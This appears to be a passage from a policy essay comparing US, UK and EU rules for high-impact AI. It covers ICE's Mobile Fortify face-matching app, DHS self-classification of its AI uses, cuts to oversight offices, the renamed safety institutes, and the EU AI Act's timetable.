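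| Safeguard | 2024, safety list only | 2024, rights list | 2025, high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment and realistic testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review by someone outside the development work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring accuracy gaps between demographic groups | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Consulting affected communities | No | Yes | A way to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Human review when people contest a decision | No | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
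| Offering a human alternative to the AI | No | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Signature of the person accepting the risk | No | No | Yes |

The merger therefore made the door camera harder to overlook, but its bias is now easier to miss because agencies can comply without comparing error rates between groups. They must still plan for unlawful discrimination and watch for breaches of civil rights law.

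The signature is an improvement because it gives the "answering" part of ownership to an identifiable person. OMB wants that person to be at the lowest appropriate level and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the results the AI is supposed to deliver. That person knows the work well but also has a reason to want the tool in use. They must receive the independent reviewer's comments before signing, but the reviewer cannot refuse on their behalf.

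### A face-matching app under both memos

Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since May 2025. An officer photographs someone's face or fingerprints, and software run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP) searches government records for a match. Both agencies are part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

Searching a database for a face produces more false matches than checking the face against one identity card. If the software mistakes two strangers for the same person once in every million comparisons, a door camera that makes one comparison per visitor will almost never let in a stranger carrying someone else's card. Press reports cited in a coalition letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2025), describe a database of 200 million images for the ICE app. At the same error rate, one search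 of that database would produce about 200 false matches. Operators can set a much stricter threshold, but if the error rate for one group of people is ten times higher, that group will still get about ten times as many false matches.

Mobile Fortify would have been on the 2024 memo's rights list, which included biometric identification by law enforcement and the use of biometrics to decide access to the border or to immigration services. ICE would have had to measure the app's accuracy across demographic groups in real conditions, and stop using it for decisions if the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Under the 2025 memo the app is high-impact, so ICE has to test it, assess its effects and offer appeals where appropriate, but is not explicitly required to compare accuracy across groups.

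By January 2026, after officers had used the app for eight months, ICE had not finished its impact assessment, monitoring rules, fail-safe or appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The new memo allowed the delay because its deadline was 3 April 2026. EPIC reports that an internal analysis found the app needed a privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing documents were enough.

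In a June 2026 update, DHS reported that it had set up sufficient monitoring. It published no results, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The same entry discloses that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. ICE can stop using the app, and one of its officials can formally accept the risk, but CBP has to do any measuring. If CBP tests its models on travellers who stand still in front of an airport camera, the results will be a poor guide to how the models perform on photographs taken on a dark street. The harm may therefore go unmeasured where it occurs, even though it has a legal category and a responsible agency.

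### How agencies classified their own systems

A single list helps only if agencies admit that their systems belong on it. Both memos let officials decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition, usually because the AI is not a "principal basis" for a decision. In January 2026 DHS reported 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that it had exempted, although OMB's list presumed them to be high-impact.

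One exempt tool, built by Palantir, extracts people's addresses from records so that officers can find those people. DHS argues that the tool only outputs addresses, which officers check before deciding what to do. But the addresses determine whose doors officers knock on, and OMB says AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons leave a similar gap.

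This habit predates the merged list. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that under the 2024 memo, DHS first classed 33% of its uses as affecting safety or rights, then cut that to about 20%. In January 2026, 51 of its 205 active uses (25%) were classed as high-impact. The two inventories cover different systems, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that moving to a single category shrank the share of uses under stricter rules.

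Agencies' progress varied widely when the April deadline passed. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including help with reading breast exams. The Department of Energy had moved two Microsoft office assistants out of the high-impact category, which seems reasonable for software that mostly drafts text. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had published no update. Hardly any agency had used a waiver, perhaps because reclassifying a system is easier than justifying an exception.

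DHS updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department filled in most of the missing safeguards and retired some tools, including an ICE system that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond. But CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguards it had previously listed. ICE also deleted the safeguard entries for its licence-plate reader and relabelled it a pilot, though it had been operational since September 2025. Small, short pilots are exempt from most of the rules.

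These reports show whether agencies completed a form, but not how accurate a system is, and they leave some systems out. The FBI has 139 approved uses of AI, more than double the number in its public inventory, according to FedScoop. Lawfare describes records showing that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Some omissions may have good legal grounds, such as protecting an investigation, but people can't appeal against a tool they don't know about.

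Neither memo covers the security of data fed into AI models, which OMB excludes from its definition of risks from using AI and leaves to other federal rules. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* that, according to the DHS inspector general, a company supplying face-matching equipment to airport checkpoints could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the Transportation Security Administration knowing. A leak of those images could expose travellers to identity theft. An agency could therefore complete every AI safeguard correctly without ever checking what its supplier could copy.

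### Homeland Security's civil rights office

Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security an Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties when it created the department after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The office investigated complaints and advised on policy. Under a 2023 directive, it also reviewed each new use of facial recognition, along with the privacy and technology offices. This made it the closest thing the department had to an ethics office with a say before launch.

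In February 2025 the inspector general warned that without continued governance, AI at DHS was more likely to infringe people's "safety and rights", according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. On 21 March the department announced that it was cutting nearly all of its civil rights office's roughly 150 staff, along with two other oversight offices. Its spokesperson argued that the offices obstructed immigration enforcement and duplicated other work. OMB issued its new memo on 3 April, and ICE began using Mobile Fortify in May.

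Three advocacy groups sued in April, arguing that only Congress can abolish an office that Congress has created. In May 2025 the department told the court, and said in a posted notice, that the civil rights office still existed and would carry out its legal duties. The lawsuit therefore won a public commitment but did not bring back the staff who had done the work. The law requires an officer and a list of functions but sets no minimum number of investigators, and the statute behind the Pentagon's weapons testing office has the same weakness.

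The OMB memo requires large agencies to have an AI governance board that includes officials responsible for civil rights and civil liberties. One person can fill that role, but without staff to investigate complaints, that person will have little to tell the board about people whom a face-matching app has wrongly identified.

### From safety institutes to security institutes

The United States and the United Kingdom both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test the strongest models, and both renamed them in 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute, part of NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new centre was to work with companies on voluntary standards and test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

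CAISI still examines some questions about speech. When it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it counted how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Other agencies, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, handle unequal results for, say, job applicants of different races. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a practice harms one group more than another without proof of intent. When an AI system makes more errors for one group, the harm is usually of this kind. Two changes in the same month weakened the federal duty to measure such gaps and the federal effort to punish them.

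In February 2025, UK Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented this as protecting citizens from people who would use AI against them, and said the institute's work would not change. However, its original plans had included AI's effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities.

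The strongest argument for the change is that Britain already has regulators with legal powers over those subjects, while the institute has none and tests companies' models by agreement. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law. The Information Commissioner's Office oversees the use of personal data, including in automated decisions. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which also requires platforms to consider users' freedom of expression. A small technical institute could easily do all of this work worse than the regulators do.

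These regulators, by contrast, are weak at measurement. The institute can test some models before release, but the equality regulator usually learns of a problem from people a system has already affected. The two bodies also attend different forums. The main forum for digital regulators includes the data protection, communications, competition and financial authorities, but not the equality regulator.

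A 2020 court case shows that police who deploy facial recognition are responsible for checking it for bias. The Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether its live face-matching software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, but the judges did not accept this as an excuse. The lack of checks was established only because a private citizen, Ed Bridges, brought a claim.

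The division is less clear for chatbots. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about self-harm more often to people who write in a minority dialect. The institute might test the self-harm safeguards only in standard English. The equality commission could act on discrimination if someone brought it evidence, and Ofcom could act only if the law covered that chatbot, the difficulty it met with Grok. Each body would be responsible for part of the harm, but no British law makes any of them responsible for finding that the safeguards fail more often for people who write in that dialect.

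The institute also studies risks beyond weapons and crime. Its researchers helped run experiments with nearly 77,000 people on how well 19 AI models could change political opinions, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A public body has therefore taken on some of the work of investigating and measuring a risk that OpenAI dropped from its safety framework, but it has no power to delay a model that scores too high.

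### One European definition, several authorities

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk based on the danger they pose to health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, policing, migration control and emergency triage. Article 9 requires developers to look for all three kinds of danger in one continuous process and reduce them before sale.

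The hospital triage model ranked patients too low if they needed an interpreter. This fault delays treatment and treats people unequally, so under Article 9 the developer could not leave either problem to another office. If the hospital is public or provides a public service, Article 27 requires it to assess the model's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The hospital would describe which groups the model could harm and how it would address that harm, then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale obey the law.

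Under the EU AI Act, the market authority can demand documents, test the system and order the developer to correct or withdraw it. Article 77 gives narrower powers to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. They can obtain the documents that the Act requires, and if these don't show whether someone's rights were violated, they can ask the market authority to organise a technical test. The Act doesn't let them order a withdrawal, but they keep any powers they have under other laws.

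| Part of ownership | Who holds it for the triage model under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Looking | Developer, hospital and the national equality body |
| Measuring | Developer, or the market authority, including at the equality body's request |
| Stopping or changing | Developer, hospital and market authority |
| Answering | Developer and hospital, which can face fines |

On paper, this design assigns ownership more fully than the other two, but much depends on one authority acting on another's request. An equality body may recognise that patients who use interpreters need separate figures, while product inspectors may see a system that flags 94% of urgent cases and has its paperwork in order. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that rights bodies should get documents through the market authority instead of asking companies directly. That would spare companies duplicate requests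 and make inspectors aware of each concern, but rights bodies would depend on the inspectors for both documents and tests.

The division is narrower in policing and migration, where the Act requires member states to give market surveillance to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. If a European immigration service adopted an app like Mobile Fortify, inspectors from a body that already protects a fundamental right could stop it. They might have less expertise in physical dangers, such as those that arise when officers act on a wrong match.

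Most of this is still in the future. The Act's high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. As of December 2026 the timetable is:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
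| Article 77 powers for rights bodies | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI "nudification" tools | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9 and 27 for listed uses, such as hiring and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Rights bodies therefore have the power to see documents that nobody yet has to write for most high-risk systems. One exception is live facial recognition by police in public places, which the Act bans except for a few purposes, such as searching for a missing person. This rule has applied since 2025, so police normally need a fundamental rights assessment before using the technology.

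It is too early to tell whether the joint definition leads to joint enforcement of the high-risk rules. National preparations show how many bodies would have to cooperate. Ireland initially named nine under Article 77, including its data protection, human rights and environmental authorities and the ombudsman for children. Useful early evidence would be how many tests rights bodies request, how many of those the market authorities carry out, and how many systems change as a result.

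The rules for general-purpose models do apply, and they suggest that safety and rights can be separated in practice even when the law defines them together. The Act defines the "systemic risk" of the largest models to include harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and safety. But the code of practice that most leading developers signed in 2025 requires them to assess four risks every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the only one of these that an ethics team would traditionally have claimed. Developers should consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but the code does not name a specific one that they must always assess.

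The Act's high-risk rules generally apply to a system already in use only if its developer significantly changes its design, but systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A government office that installs a flawed model in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the Act required anyone to assess its effects on safety and rights together.
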